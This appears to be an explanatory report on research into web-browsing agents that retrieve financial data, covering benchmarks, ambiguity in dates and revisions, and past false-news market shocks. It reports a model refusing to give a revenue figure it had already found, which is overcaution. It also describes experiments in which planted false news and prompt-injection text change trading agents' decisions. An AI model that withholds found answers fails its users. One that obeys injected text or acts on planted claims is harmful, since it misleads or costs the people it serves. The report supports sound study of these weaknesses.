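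In their follow-up, *EconSkills*, Quan and Liu (2026) turned 50 successful runs into written procedures to test whether directions help agents. Each procedure gives the route through the site, ways to verify the figure, and advice for when a step fails. For a European Central Bank exchange rate, for example, the agent is told to set both date fields to the same day, check that the rate is not inverted, and check for a non-business day if there is no value.

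They then gave gpt-5-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, 100 variants of the same tasks, three times each. With the matching procedure it succeeded in 49.3% of runs, compared with 41.0% without, and needed about 16 steps instead of 20. The procedure turned 46 failures into successes, but also 21 successes into failures. Even with the procedure, the agent failed in about half of the runs, so finding the route is only part of the difficulty. These scores are not comparable with the 46.9% from 2025, because every task was a variant of one that an agent had already solved. They are also weak evidence about the best models of late 2026. The researchers also had to correct four reference answers because the official sources had changed the values.

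*WebDS* (Hsu, Yam and colleagues, 2025) tests agents on longer assignments. Its 870 tasks on 29 websites start with finding data and may end with a chart, a regression or a forum post. Browser Use, an open-source agent framework, completes about 80% of the tasks in WebVoyager, the general browsing test described above. For WebDS, the paper's summary gives its completion rate as 15%, but the results table lists 12.9% or 13.2%, depending on the model. Six people with data science experience achieved about 90%. A revised version of the paper adds a result of 22.2% with GPT-5.1, a model from November 2025.

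The gap between the two tests is partly due to the analysis that WebDS requires, but Browser Use with GPT-5.1 completed only 38.1% of the easy tasks, which involve one website and no extra tools. A high score on WebVoyager is therefore a poor predictor of how well an agent retrieves statistics.

Hsu and colleagues also read 764 failed runs. In about 40% of them, the agent had reached the relevant information but misread it, left out the decisive number, or used a similar dataset instead. Only about 4% were navigation failures, such as opening the website of the American Physical Therapy Association instead of the American Public Transportation Association. In EconWebArena, o4-mini more often failed before it reached the figure. The difference is probably due to the tasks, since finding one number on an official portal may involve going through many menus, while a WebDS task involves much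 more work once the page is open.

### Blocked pages and substitute sources

People usually look elsewhere for the same information when they hit a paywall or dead link, and a useful agent should too. But it is hard to find a replacement that still answers the user's question. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AgentHeal* with 855 tasks in which the source the user asked for is blocked by a barrier such as a CAPTCHA, paywall, login, rate limit or removed page, and trying again does not help. Average success fell from 89.4% without a barrier to 43.7% with one.

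An agent can succeed in this test without finding an answer, because the right response depends on what it can still reach. The same applies to financial sources.

| What the agent can still reach | A financial example | What it should do |
|---|---|---|
| A copy of the same version | An archived snapshot of a results announcement that the company has taken down | Use it |
| Another version | The first estimate of quarterly GDP, when the user asked for the revised one | Use it and say that it is another version |
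| Only a look-alike | An unsourced table of GDP figures on an investment blog | Give no figure and say what blocked the page |

When only the user can unlock the page, for instance by logging in, the agent should ask for help. It also fails the task if it breaks the site's access rules, for example by solving a CAPTCHA on the user's behalf or extracting text from behind a paywall. The instructions did not mention these rules, because Liu and colleagues expect an agent to respect them by default.

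Aggregators are harder to judge because their figures often, but not always, match the company's filing. An agent can reasonably use such a figure if it names the aggregator and says it could not open the filing.

The agents in AgentHeal often mistook look-alikes with the right title and topic for the source they needed. They rarely asked the user for help, even when only the user could unlock the page, and they wasted many steps on retries. In one WebDS run, such a substitution produced a wrong number. The agent could not retrieve the number of an artist's releases from MusicBrainz, a music database, so it used the total from Wikipedia, which counted only unique releases, although the question was about all of them. The same error can easily occur with a company's revenue or a country's unemployment rate.

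In the artificial part of AgentHeal, every candidate source contained a different number, so the researchers could tell from the agent's answer alone which page it had used. Real sources usually agree or differ only slightly, so a user checking whether the agent opened the filing has to look at the record of its tool calls.

### Databases instead of pages

A structured data interface, such as the financial data server described earlier, avoids most of these obstacles because the agent has no menus to find or charts to read. *FinRetrieval* (Kim and Huang, 2026) used 500 questions to test how much this helps. Each has a single number as its answer, such as the value of raw materials and supplies held by Covestro, a German chemicals company, at the end of 2020 (537 million euros).

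The study tested 14 configurations of four models from late 2025. Some agents had only web search, while others also had three database tools, connected through the Model Context Protocol, for identifying the company, listing its data series and fetching values. Each model ran with and without extended reasoning, except Gemini 3 Pro, whose reasoning could only be turned down to a low setting. GPT-5.2 graded the answers.

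| Tools and mode | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web search only | 23.0% | not tested | 51.2% | 64.0% |
| Web search only, extended reasoning | 19.8% | not tested | 70.8% | 69.2% |
| With database | 88.0% | 81.8% | 80.2% | 86.6% |
| With database, extended reasoning | 90.8% | 86.0% | 89.2% | 90.6% |

The database improved the score of every model tested with and without it. With extended reasoning, it added 71 points to Claude Opus 4.5's score, but only 21 to Gemini 3 Pro's and 18 to GPT-5.2's. Claude's gain does not show that agents cannot find financial data on the web, or that databases solve the problem.

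Claude's search tool returned only snippets, the few lines of text that a search engine shows under each result. According to the main text of the paper, the OpenAI and Google tools could open whole pages and read tables in PDF files. (According to an appendix, however, all the models were limited to snippets.) The test therefore compared complete products, as Kim and Huang acknowledge, and Claude's low score partly reflects its search tool.

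Claude also gave up on 55% of the questions, compared with 8% for GPT-5.2 and under 1% for Gemini. It either kept searching until it reached the two-minute limit per question or declined to answer. In one example, a snippet contained the requested revenue figure, but Claude replied that it could not verify the number from primary sources and advised the user to check the company's investor relations page.

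Kim and Huang count such a reply as a failure, just like a wrong number, but the two are very different for someone about to trade on the answer. If the 55% refers to the run with extended reasoning, Claude gave a wrong figure for about 25% of the questions, GPT-5.2 for about 21% and Gemini for about 30%. Caution alone does not explain Claude's failures, because when it did give a figure, it was right less than half the time, compared with about 77% for GPT-5.2 and 70% for Gemini.

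The test's design also favours the database. Both researchers work for Daloopa, which supplies the database, and they based every question on a value in it. An agent with the database tools could therefore always find the answer there, while an investor may ask about a company or an event that the database does not cover. The reference answers also came from Daloopa. If its staff had copied a figure wrongly, an agent that repeated the error would pass, and one that found the true figure on the web would fail. Linking each value to its source document and removing values that nobody had checked by hand reduce this risk.

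Even under these conditions, the best configuration got 46 of the 500 questions wrong. It used the wrong period in 29 of these, mostly because of how the database labels fiscal years, and the wrong data series in nine, for example gross production instead of net production. An agent has to find the right series in a database, just as it has to find the right page on the web. Claude Opus 4.5 answered 92.9% of questions correctly when its first search for a series returned the right one, but only 76.6% when it did not. Of the failed first searches that the researchers examined, more than half failed because the agent's keywords did not match the name of the series.

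A database can make such an error harder to notice, because the wrong series also comes back as a precise, labelled number. FinRetrieval supports only the claim that an agent from late 2025 was much more likely to retrieve a figure from a database that held it than from the web. Search tools have changed since then, so the gap may be smaller for newer agents.

Many official sources offer no structured interface, as Liu and Quan point out, and the interfaces that exist differ in format and coverage between institutions. An agent with a database will therefore still need the web for some questions. All the agents with database tools in FinRetrieval could also search the web, so they may still have been able to answer when the database lacked a value. The user of such an agent needs to know whether a number came from the database or a web page.

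## Which figure is meant: dates, definitions and revisions

As in the Centene example, an agent can copy a number correctly and still give the user the wrong figure because the definition doesn't match. The number may also be for a different day or quarter, or come from a version that the issuer has since revised. A user who asks for "the latest" figure leaves much of this unspecified, so the agent has to work out which figure the user means.

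### What "current" means

If a user asked on 10 July 2025 how many jobs the US economy had added in the latest month, the answer would depend on four dates.

| Date | Meaning | In this example |
|---|---|---|
| Day of the question | The day on which the user asks | 10 July 2025 |
| Cutoff | The last day from which the answer may use information | 10 July 2025, unless the user sets an earlier one |
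| Observation period | The day, quarter or year that the figure describes | June 2025 |
| Publication date | The day on which the issuer released the figure | 3 July 2025 |

The current figure is the value for the latest observation period that the issuer had published by the cutoff, including any revisions published by then. On 10 July this was an increase of 147,000 jobs in June, which the US Bureau of Labor Statistics had published a week earlier. With a cutoff of 30 June, which a user might set to reconstruct what investors knew at the end of the quarter, the current figure would have been an increase of 139,000 jobs in May.

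By this definition, a current figure can be months old. One question in *LiveSearch* is about a Chinese deposit rate, and in mid-September 2026 the right answer was still 1.30%, observed on 15 January. Even a share price can be a few days old. On Monday 14 September 2026, the last complete US trading session was Friday's, so the latest closing price was from 11 September.

Databases contain other dates that an agent can confuse with these. *BuySideFlow* (Bo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a test of agents that query a Chinese financial database, also distinguishes the date a fact takes effect from the time someone entered or updated the record. For example, a fund manager's appointment takes effect on 23 December, but the fund discloses it on 25 December. An analysis limited to what the public knew on 24 December can't use the appointment, although the manager was already in charge.

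A stale figure has the right definition but has been replaced by a newer figure. A figure can also be up to date but have the wrong definition, such as a share's after-hours price when the user wanted the closing price. An agent can correct a stale figure by using a more recent page, but if the definition is wrong, that page will only give it a newer version of the wrong quantity.

### A test whose answers change every day

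*LiveSearch*, published in October 2026 by researchers at the Chinese AI company StepFun and several universities, keeps its reference answers current by storing each question with a short program that computes the answer. The program calls a professional financial data service, selects one value from the reply and formats it. Each question uses a phrase such as "the most recent trading day", never a calendar date. Every day, an automatic job moves the program's dates forward, runs it again and saves the result as that day's reference answer.

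The agents cannot use the data service and must find the value through ordinary web search. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash answered 76.7% of the questions correctly, Claude Opus 5 76.2%, GPT-6 Astra and StepFun's own Step 5 Preview 74.5% each, GLM-5.3 73.3% and Kimi K3 70.9%. The paper does not state how many questions these scores cover. If they cover about 110, as in its other experiments, each score has a sampling error of about eight points either way, which is too large to rank the models reliably.

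The researchers then followed 109 questions from 14 to 16 September 2026. The reference answer changed at least once for 76 of them. The previous day's answer failed for 66 questions on the second day and 68 on the third. Two-day-old answers failed for 71, so most of the failures appeared after only one day.

These numbers apply more to market data than to financial questions in general, because the researchers chose questions whose answers they expected to change daily. The answers to all 18 questions about US share data changed, as did the answers to 45 of 54 about Hong Kong share data, while interest rates hardly moved. For questions about annual revenue, yesterday's answer would nearly always still be right. An agent that saves earlier answers to avoid repeating searches therefore needs a different expiry date for each kind of figure.

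An unchanged answer doesn't prove that a figure is stale, either. For 17 questions, the observation period moved forward but the published value stayed the same. Four answers from 14 September were wrong on the 15th and right again on the 16th. In one case, a share's daily price change, after rounding, went from −0.01 to 0.01 and back to −0.01 Hong Kong dollars. An agent that gave the two-day-old figure on 16 September would have been marked correct without checking the right day, so an answer should always include its observation period.

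An earlier test, *FinSearchComp* (Hu, Jiao and colleagues, 2026), also used live data, checking answers to 244 time-sensitive questions, such as the latest opening price of Starbucks, after the markets had closed. The researchers ran the test in August 2025 on models that are now old. Grok 4 had the best score on Western markets, 87.3%, but scored only 64.9% on Greater China. ByteDance's DouBao scored 61.2% on Western markets and 88.3% on Greater China. Most of the researchers work for ByteDance, so the company was testing its own product. Human experts scored 100% on both sets, and nearly every model without web search scored zero.

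Access to financial data probably accounts for much of the variation between products. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 37.3% on the time-sensitive questions when used through DeepSeek's own website and 69.2% in Tencent's YuanBao app, which added a financial data plug-in. The two products may differ in other ways, so the plug-in may not explain the whole gap.

In this part of the test, Hu and colleagues told the LLM judge to check only the numbers, because time zones and market holidays make dates hard to compare. An agent could therefore attach the wrong day to the right price and still pass. For some exchange rates, any value within the day's range counted as correct.

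### The same question two days later

*LiveSearch* also compared three models on the same 85 questions on 14 and 16 September 2026, each time against that day's reference answers.

| Model | Correct on 14 September | Correct on 16 September | Right, then wrong | Wrong, then right | Correct on both days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 57 | 57 | 11 | 11 | 46 |
| Kimi K3 | 60 | 57 | 11 | 8 | 49 |
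| GLM-5.3 | 59 | 57 | 12 | 10 | 47 |

DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 67% on both days, but 22 of its 85 results changed, and it was right both times on only 54% of the questions. The overall score stayed the same because the gains and losses cancelled out. Someone who checks the same list of figures every morning would notice the individual changes much more than the overall score.

The comparison probably overstates how erratic the models are. Each model answered each question only once per day, so we cannot separate chance from a lasting change. The reference value also differed between the two days for 56 of the questions, so the agent had to find a new number. The old number might have been in a search snippet and the new one deep in a table.

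The reference values for the other 29 questions were the same on both days, which makes the comparison cleaner. Each model got 21 of these questions right on 14 September. Two days later, DeepSeek got six of those 21 wrong, GLM-5.3 five and Kimi K3 three, and no model correctly answered a question it had missed the first time. Chance alone would probably have produced some improvements too. Perhaps the search results or the pages had changed, or the agents used a newer number when the old one was still correct. Running each model several times on the same day would show how much of the variation comes from the models themselves.

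### Right numbers for another question

Many of the agents' errors in *LiveSearch* came from using figures that were correct on the page but did not match the definition in the question. The agents rarely failed because they searched too little. They usually ran several searches and compared two or three pages before answering.

When a company splits its shares, the price per share falls although nobody has lost money, so data services adjust the prices before or after the split. Apple split each share into four on 31 August 2020. In one question, Hu and colleagues ask for the unadjusted change between the last closing price before this split and the first opening price after it.

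| Method | Close on 28 August | Open on 31 August | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unadjusted | $499.23 | $127.58 | −$371.65 |
| Divide earlier prices by four | $124.81 | $127.58 | +$2.77 |
| Multiply later prices by four | $499.23 | $510.32 | +$11.09 |

Both adjusted series show the shareholder's true gain of 2.2%, but the changes in dollars differ, and all three are correct under their own method. Services also treat dividends differently, which produces more versions. Several of the LiveSearch questions ask for back-adjusted prices of Hong Kong shares, which correspond to the last row of the table. Agents failed when they took the price from a portal that used another method or recomputed it from the split history. Hu and colleagues avoided adjusted prices in their own questions because these prices differ between databases.

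Agents also replaced a reported figure with an estimate. They calculated the value of one day's trades in a US share by multiplying the number of shares traded by the closing price. For Walmart on 27 August 2025, this gives 12,925,656 × $96.08, or about $1,241.9 million, while the reported value was $1,241.1 million. The two differ because most trades took place at prices other than the closing price. The difference is tiny here but would be larger on a day when the price moved sharply.

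The "latest session" is harder to define for a share that doesn't trade every day. In *LiveSearch*, it means the most recent session in which the share traded. Public websites may instead show a row for the latest calendar day with a volume of zero, and some agents reported that row. Their answer had the right share and a true number, and a user who wanted to know whether the share traded that day would have preferred it. The test marks it wrong because its program defines "latest session" differently.

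The last of these cases concerns the yield on two-year Chinese government bonds. Some agents reported 1.247% from an aggregator, while others found 1.2439% on the official yield curve. The gap of 0.0031 percentage points changes the value of a 100 million yuan holding by roughly 6,000 yuan, which would matter to few private investors. The paper does not explain why the numbers differ. The aggregator's figure could be older, or could come from a single trade or quote instead of the fitted curve. An agent that sees only the two numbers can't tell whether it has an outdated figure or a different measure.

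The same kinds of error are common on public databases outside finance. In *SGR-BENCH*, Li, Shen and colleagues (2026) gave agents 100 tasks on sites, such as those for official statistics or environmental records, where the answer appears only after the user sets the right filters. They examined 156 failed runs by eight agents, including ones using GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and recorded the first error in each that the agent did not recover from.

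The most common cause, in 37.2% of the runs, was retrieval-scope drift, where the agent looked at the wrong set of records, such as those for another period or jurisdiction. Another 27.6% involved criterion mismatch, where the agent found relevant records but applied the wrong definition, time window or rule. Agents misread a value on the page in only about 8% of the runs.

In one task, Gemini 3.1 Pro had to analyse complaints to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau that matched the words "medical" or "doctor". It searched for "medical bills" or "doctors" instead, got 2,311 complaints rather than the correct 585, and carried out the whole analysis on the wrong records. In runs with such a criterion mismatch, agents scored 52.5% on individual values but only 7.3% on complete rows. A user who spot-checks a few cells in such a table could easily conclude that it is correct.

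### Fiscal years, restated accounts and adjusted earnings

The chip maker Nvidia reported revenue of $60.9 billion for fiscal 2024, which ended on 28 January 2024, and $130.5 billion for fiscal 2025, which covers most of calendar 2024. An agent asked for "Nvidia's revenue in 2024" could therefore quote an official figure and still be wrong by a factor of more than two. Hu and colleagues use this question as an example of bad wording and recommend asking for "fiscal year 2024".

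Even that wording can be ambiguous, because databases number fiscal years differently. In the FinRetrieval test, the database labelled the year from April 2022 to March 2023 as 2022, while agents asked for 2023. Kim and Huang found that Claude Opus 4.5 answered about 96% of questions correctly for companies whose year ends in December, but only 65% for those whose year ends in March. The size of the gap is uncertain because the second group had only 17 questions. The evidence that year numbering caused the gap is stronger, since most of this agent's errors came from using the wrong period.

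People make the same mistake. One question is about the last quarter of fiscal 2015 at the gun maker Smith & Wesson. Kim and Huang say this quarter ran from January to March, but the company's fiscal year ended in April, so the quarter ran from February to April.

Forecasts need two dates, one for the period they describe and one for the day the company made them. In March 2021, the software company Domo forecast revenue of at least $56.5 million for the first quarter of its fiscal 2022. An agent asked for that March forecast looked up the quarter in the database and returned $60 million, which came from a later announcement. The later figure is better for a user who wants the newest forecast, but an investor checking whether Domo beat its original forecast needs the earlier one.

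Companies also restate past results, sometimes to correct an error but often because the business has changed and the old figures are no longer comparable. Johnson & Johnson originally reported sales of $94.9 billion for 2022. In 2023 it separated from its consumer health business, Kenvue, and restated its 2022 sales as $80.0 billion, excluding Kenvue. Its 2023 sales of $85.2 billion were 6.5% higher than the restated figure, but an agent that took each year's sales from that year's annual report would find a fall of about 10%. In this case, an agent should use the restated figure to measure growth and the original to judge what investors knew in early 2023.

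Johnson & Johnson's 2023 results also show how much the choice of earnings measure can matter. US companies have to report earnings under GAAP, the official accounting rules, but many also publish adjusted earnings that leave out items they consider unusual. Johnson & Johnson reported GAAP earnings from continuing operations of $5.20 per share, down 15.3%. Its adjusted earnings were $9.92 per share, up 11.1%, mainly because they left out a large charge for lawsuits over its talc products. Including Kenvue, GAAP earnings were $13.72 per share. An agent could therefore report that earnings rose or that they fell, and cite the company either way.

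### Revised statistics and archives of old versions

Statistics offices publish early estimates and revise them as more data arrives. The June 2025 jobs figure from the example above changed twice within about two months.

| Publication date | Change in US jobs in June 2025 |
|---|---|
| 3 July 2025 | +147,000 |
| 1 August 2025 | +14,000 |
| 5 September 2025 | −13,000 |

All three rows cover June 2025, so an agent that checks only whether a page is about that month could take the figure from any of them. A news article from July would still give 147,000, which was accurate when the article was published.

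Agents often miss such revisions. *OfficeQA Pro* (2026), from the data company Databricks, tests agents on questions about almost a century of US Treasury Bulletins, in which later issues often revise earlier numbers. For instance, the December 2013 issue revised figures from September of that year. The agents tended to stop at the first plausible value without looking for a later version. Given all the documents, they answered an average of 34.1% of the questions correctly, although poor scans and complicated tables also contributed to the failures.

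An agent can retrieve earlier versions of economic data from an archive such as ALFRED, which the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis runs as a companion to its FRED database. A user chooses a data series and a past date, and ALFRED returns the values as they stood on that date. An agent can use it to check whether a number in an old article was a mistake or the first estimate.

Testing a trading rule fairly on past data also requires archives. For example, a rule might be to buy shares whenever the latest jobs figure exceeds 100,000. An investor following it would have bought on 3 July 2025, when the published figure was 147,000. A test that uses the revised figure of −13,000 would show no purchase, so it would measure the results of decisions that no investor could have made at the time. The SEC's EDGAR database serves a similar purpose for company accounts because it keeps original and amended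 filings with their dates.

Agents do not always use dates properly, even when the dates are available. Bo and colleagues gave nine agent configurations 408 research tasks on a fixed copy of a financial database, most of them tied to what investors could have known on particular dates. The models included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Between 16.2% and 36.8% of the results were correct. The researchers then audited 900 runs. Of the 380 that had given the right result, 193 had broken the rules on dates.

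Some agents used an annual report for a December decision because the report's period ended in December, although the company did not publish it until March. Others built a list of companies for a past date from those still on the exchange today, which leaves out companies that have since left it. Such errors may leave a result unchanged or distort it badly. The audit does not show how often they would have changed a result, and its agents queried a database instead of the web.

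### When an agent should ask

An agent that finds two possible meanings can choose one, report both or ask the user. Asking every time would make the agent tiresome to use, and many ambiguities don't matter. For example, both figures above for the two-year Chinese bond yield round to 1.2%, so the difference doesn't matter to a user who wants one decimal place.

An agent should ask which figure the user means when the possible meanings lead to different conclusions and neither the question nor the earlier conversation settles the matter. For example, one measure of Johnson & Johnson's 2023 earnings fell while another rose. Asking is worthwhile when q × L is greater than c, where q is the probability that the user meant the other definition, L is the loss from using the wrong one, and c is the cost of interrupting the user. If the chance of error is 20% and an interruption costs one dollar,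 the agent should ask when the possible loss exceeds five dollars. The possible loss may be smaller than that for a casual question about a company, but rarely for an investment decision.

Reporting both figures is often better than asking the user which one they want. "Earnings per share were $5.20 under GAAP and $9.92 on the company's adjusted measure" takes a few seconds to read and doesn't make the user wait. Reporting every version stops working when the figure feeds into a longer calculation, because three inputs with two meanings each give eight possible results. The agent should then ask before it starts. If it runs overnight with nobody to answer, the user needs to choose the definitions in advance.

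An agent can sometimes correct its choice of dates by rereading the question. *Mint-Agent* (2026) includes a run in which an agent had to forecast the quarterly revenue of the chip maker TSMC. The agent first averaged growth over four years, then noticed that the task required the years 2022 to 2024 and recalculated. The developers selected this run as a success, so it shows only that such a correction is possible.

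An agent that stops at the first plausible number won't notice that another figure also fits the question, so it can't ask which one is meant. The guide that Hu and colleagues wrote for their question writers could serve as a checklist for finding these ambiguities. It covers fiscal and calendar years, GAAP and adjusted earnings, currency and units. It also covers less obvious cases, such as whether an exchange rate for the Chinese currency is the mainland or offshore rate, and how to calculate the market value of a company with shares on two exchanges.

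The tests in this section give little evidence on whether agents ask for clarification at the right time. Hu and colleagues removed ambiguous wording before testing any model, and *LiveSearch* also rewrote unclear questions. This makes the marking fair, but the scores therefore apply to users who state exactly what they want. Agents probably do worse with ordinary requests such as "How much did Nvidia make last year?" A test with one reference answer also gives no credit for asking the user a sensible question, so developers who train agents to score well on it have little reason to teach them to ask.

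## False, recycled and planted information

An agent can read a page correctly, with the right date and definition, and still give its user false information because the page is wrong. Misleading text comes in four kinds, and a check that catches one kind may miss another.

| Kind of text | Example | Would a careful person fall for it? |
|---|---|---|
| Honest error | A news site misquotes an official | Often, unless they look up the original statement |
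| Old story taken for new | A report of a past bankruptcy appears under today's date | Sometimes, though details in the text may reveal its age |
| False report meant to move a price | Someone invents a press release about a company's accounts | Often, if it arrives through a channel they trust |
| Prompt injection | Someone places text in a page so that an agent takes it for an instruction | Hardly ever, because the text is not addressed to people and may be invisible to them |

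An agent usually can't tell an honest error from a planted report, but it can check both by finding out what the company or official actually said. Prompt injection is different because it can work even if every figure on the page is correct.

### The United Airlines story of September 2008

On 10 December 2002, the Chicago Tribune reported that the parent company of United Airlines had filed for bankruptcy. On 7 September 2008, Google's news crawler found the article in a list of popular stories on the website of the Sun-Sentinel, a Florida newspaper. According to Cohen (2008), in *Update on United Airlines story*, a post on Google's news blog, the article had no dateline and the page showed only that day's date, so the crawler indexed the article as new.

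The next morning, a reporter for an investment newsletter searched the web for "bankruptcy 2008" and found the story. The newsletter's publisher told the Los Angeles Times that the date on the page had misled the reporter, who then posted the news to Bloomberg's financial terminals (*Tribune, Google trade blame in United Airlines stock fiasco*). *The Persistent Effects of a False News Shock* (Carvalho, Klagge and Moench, 2009) reconstructs what happened next.

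| Eastern time | Event | Share price |
|---|---|---|
| About 10:53 | The reporter sends the summary to Bloomberg | $11.85 |
| 11:00 | The price reaches its low | $3.00 |
| About 11:03 | The headline appears on Bloomberg News terminals | |
| About 11:07 | Nasdaq halts trading | About $8 |
| 11:16 | Bloomberg reports United's denial | Halted |
| 12:30 | Trading resumes | About $11.25 |
| Close | | $10.92 |

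The low was 76% below the previous day's close. An investor who sold 100 shares at that price received $300 for shares worth $1,092 by the evening, and Nasdaq let the trades stand (Los Angeles Times, 2008). Marketplace (2008) pointed out that the fall could have triggered stop-loss orders, which sell automatically when a price drops to a set level, so some holders may have sold without deciding to. The shares took about a week to return to the level that Carvalho and colleagues predicted from the wider market, airline shares and the oil price.

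Software gave the article the wrong date, and a person then passed it on. These accounts do not establish whether people or programs placed the first sell orders. A careful reader could have caught the mistake, because the article mentioned a share price of 97 cents when United was trading at about $12.

### The hacked Associated Press post of April 2013

At 1:07:50 pm on 23 April 2013, hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to claim falsely that two explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. The Dow Jones index fell from 14,697 to 14,554, or about 1%, according to MPR News' *Hackers compromise AP Twitter account* (2013). KQED cites a Reuters estimate that the fall briefly erased $136.5 billion from the value of the S&P 500. The Associated Press (2013) announced the hack at 1:12 pm, and prices recovered within minutes.

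Trading firms already used programs that scored the words in news articles as good or bad for a share. But Eric Hunsader, who ran the market research firm Nanex, doubted that such programs started the fall. He told Gandel (2013), in *Tweet Retreat*, that the first high-speed traders reacted 15 seconds after the post, whereas most algorithms respond within milliseconds. He inferred from this delay that people made the first trades and that algorithms joined in once prices were falling.

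Software also helped to expose the hoax. Dataminr, a service that scans posts for its clients, sent them a second alert questioning the news before AP announced the hack, according to The Week's *The AP Twitter hack*.

### The false tariff headline of April 2025

At about 8:30 am on 7 April 2025, a Fox News host asked the White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett whether President Trump would consider pausing his new tariffs for 90 days. Hassett replied only that the president would decide. At 10:11, a small account on X claimed that Hassett had said Trump was considering a pause for every country except China. An account with 850,000 followers repeated the claim two minutes later, CNBC broadcast it, and Reuters published a story crediting CNBC (Czopek, 2025, *Trump official didn’t confirm a tariff pause*).

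On 7 April, stock markets swung by $2.4 trillion between 10:08 and 10:18, according to figures in Michigan Public's *How a false X post about pausing tariffs* (2025). At 10:33, CNBC reported that the White House had called the story false, and shares fell again. Two days later, Trump announced a 90-day delay for some tariffs, but not those on China. The original headline was still false, because Hassett had not made the statement attributed to him.

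The false claim may have been an honest error. Axios' *Markets lurch on false Trump tariff pause report* (2025) attributes it to one person's misreading of the interview, but Czopek considers the origin unclear because prices began to rise at 10:09, before the first known post. Human traders reacted to the claim, cheering on the floor of the New York Stock Exchange, but none of these reports measures how much of the buying was automated.

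An agent searching the web during any of the three events would have found the same false information. However, none of them is a documented failure of a browsing agent. The first two happened before such agents existed, and no report cited here links an agent to the trades of April 2025.

### When five sources count as one

A common rule for catching false information is to accept a figure if several sources agree on it. Suppose five websites report that a company has lost its largest customer, and any single attempt to establish such a fact is wrong 10% of the time. How strongly their agreement supports the story depends on how each website got it.

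| How the sites got the story | Independent sources | Chance that all five are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| All five copy one wire story | 1 | 10% |
| Four copy the wire story and one asks the company | 2 | 1% |
| Each site checks the fact separately | 5 | 0.001% |

An agent that counts websites would treat all three cases alike, although the risk in the top row is 10,000 times the risk in the bottom row.

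Two sources are independent only if each learned the fact by its own route and an error in one does not make the same error in the other more likely. Sources can have different names, web addresses and wording without being independent. For example, two reporters who misread the same unclear press release aren't independent, even if neither has seen the other's article.

On the morning of the tariff headline, an agent could have found the claim on X, CNBC and Reuters without finding any independent confirmation. The owner of the larger X account told the Wall Street Journal that the rising market had helped make the headline seem credible. If traders were already reacting to the same rumour, the rise in prices was not independent evidence that it was true.

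An agent should trace each report to its origin and count the origins. This takes extra page fetches, and it fails when a site does not say where it got its information. To find out what a company reported, an agent should use the company's own filing rather than count sources, because the filing outweighs any number of websites.

*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) tested the effect of unanimous commentary on trading agents in a simulated stock market. In every round, all the agents saw a signal of the share's fair value and eight comments, each claiming that the signal was 25 to 30% too high. The comments added no independent evidence, but the agents believed them and sold, which pushed the price away from fair value. With neutral commentary, all three models tested kept the price closer to fair value than random trading did.

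### What trading agents did with false news

In the largest of these experiments, *Fake News, Real Crashes* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) measured how often false text changes a trading decision. The agent traded 15 US stocks using GPT-4o-mini, an older, cheap OpenAI model. It received prices, technical indicators and news, and answered with an order to buy, sell or hold. The researchers added an invented news item and counted the attack as successful if the agent changed its action or the number of shares. In 150 repeat runs without an invented item, the decision never changed.

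Invented financial information changed 61.7% of decisions, while text that tried to give the agent new instructions changed 13.8%. Concrete false events worked best, at 79.1%, and vague claims about market mood worked in 50.7% of runs. The agent relied heavily on superficial signs of credibility. One claim that had always worked never did once the researchers removed those signs without changing the alleged event.

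Adding as many as 240 ordinary headlines did not weaken the strongest attack. These headlines were about the wider economy, so none contradicted the false claim. Wang and Saxena left to future work the more useful test of adding genuine reports about the same company.

Larger models resisted only some of the attacks. Five of the strongest items changed 65% of GPT-4o-mini's decisions, 44% of GPT-4o's and 45% of GPT-5's. A test that labels its false news as adversarial can make a model look immune. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ignored every labelled item, but the same items changed 46% of its decisions when they appeared as ordinary headlines.

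A decision changed by false information does not always lose money. Wang and Saxena replayed two months of trading in six stocks, with $10,000 of capital and $10,000 of borrowed money per stock. Repeated false good news left the account $1,309 better off on average than without the attack, mostly because one stock rose sharply. It also increased the account's largest fall from its peak by 7.9 percentage points. Repeated false bad news cost $309 on average. A single false item made little difference.

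In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, Wang and Saxena (2026) tested three newer models, all from 2026, with a position of 300 shares. The models saw either an invented, unsourced report of an SEC investigation or one of four hoaxes that had moved real markets. One hoax was a fake press release in 2000 that cost the technology company Emulex $2.2 billion of market value in 16 minutes. The table shows how often each model sold.

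| False report | GPT-5.6 Luna | DeepSeek V4 Flash | Gemini 3.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented SEC investigation | 77% | 100% | 100% |
| Emulex press release, 2000 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| AP post, 2013, without Obama's name | Almost never | 99% | 96% |
| Explosion at the Pentagon, 2023 | Almost never | 99% | 90% |
| Fake Eli Lilly post, 2022 | 0% | 25% | 97% |

Luna usually replied that the reports of explosions needed confirmation, but it was less cautious about the press release. When the AP post included Obama's name, Gemini sold in only 28% of cases, and most of its other replies identified the post as the 2013 hack or a hoax. Gemini apparently recognized the event, which would not help it with a new hoax.

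In both studies, the agents had to choose an order using only the text they were given, so the results show how models treat unconfirmed news when they must decide at once. The results probably overstate the risk for an agent that checks the company's website first, but an agent that only looks for more headlines could still find copies of the same claim.

Other experiments found smaller or less consistent effects. *AutoRedTrader* (2026) subtly changed tone and emphasis, and 26.67% of its attacks on Bitcoin data succeeded, according to Wang and Saxena. They also cite Rizvani and colleagues, who lowered a trading system's annual return by up to 17.7 percentage points by altering headlines in ways invisible to people. When *TradeTrap* (2025) fed coordinated fake news to an agent that chose its own steps, the agent's returns moved back towards the market benchmark. An agent with a fixed sequence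 of steps had steadier returns, but false stories still influenced its decisions.

### Text addressed to the agent

Prompt injection is possible because a language model receives its user's request and the text of a web page in the same form, as words in its transcript. The model has to distinguish its user's instructions from material it should only read. If it gets this wrong, it may abandon the task, slant its summary or make a tool call that the user never wanted.

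The 13.8% success rate for instructions in the GPT-4o-mini experiment does not measure how well browsing agents resist prompt injection. The agent tested had no tools, so one of the four types of attack could not work as intended. Excluding that type, the rate was 16.2%. The attacks were also fixed in advance and carried a label, whereas a real attacker can revise a text until it works.

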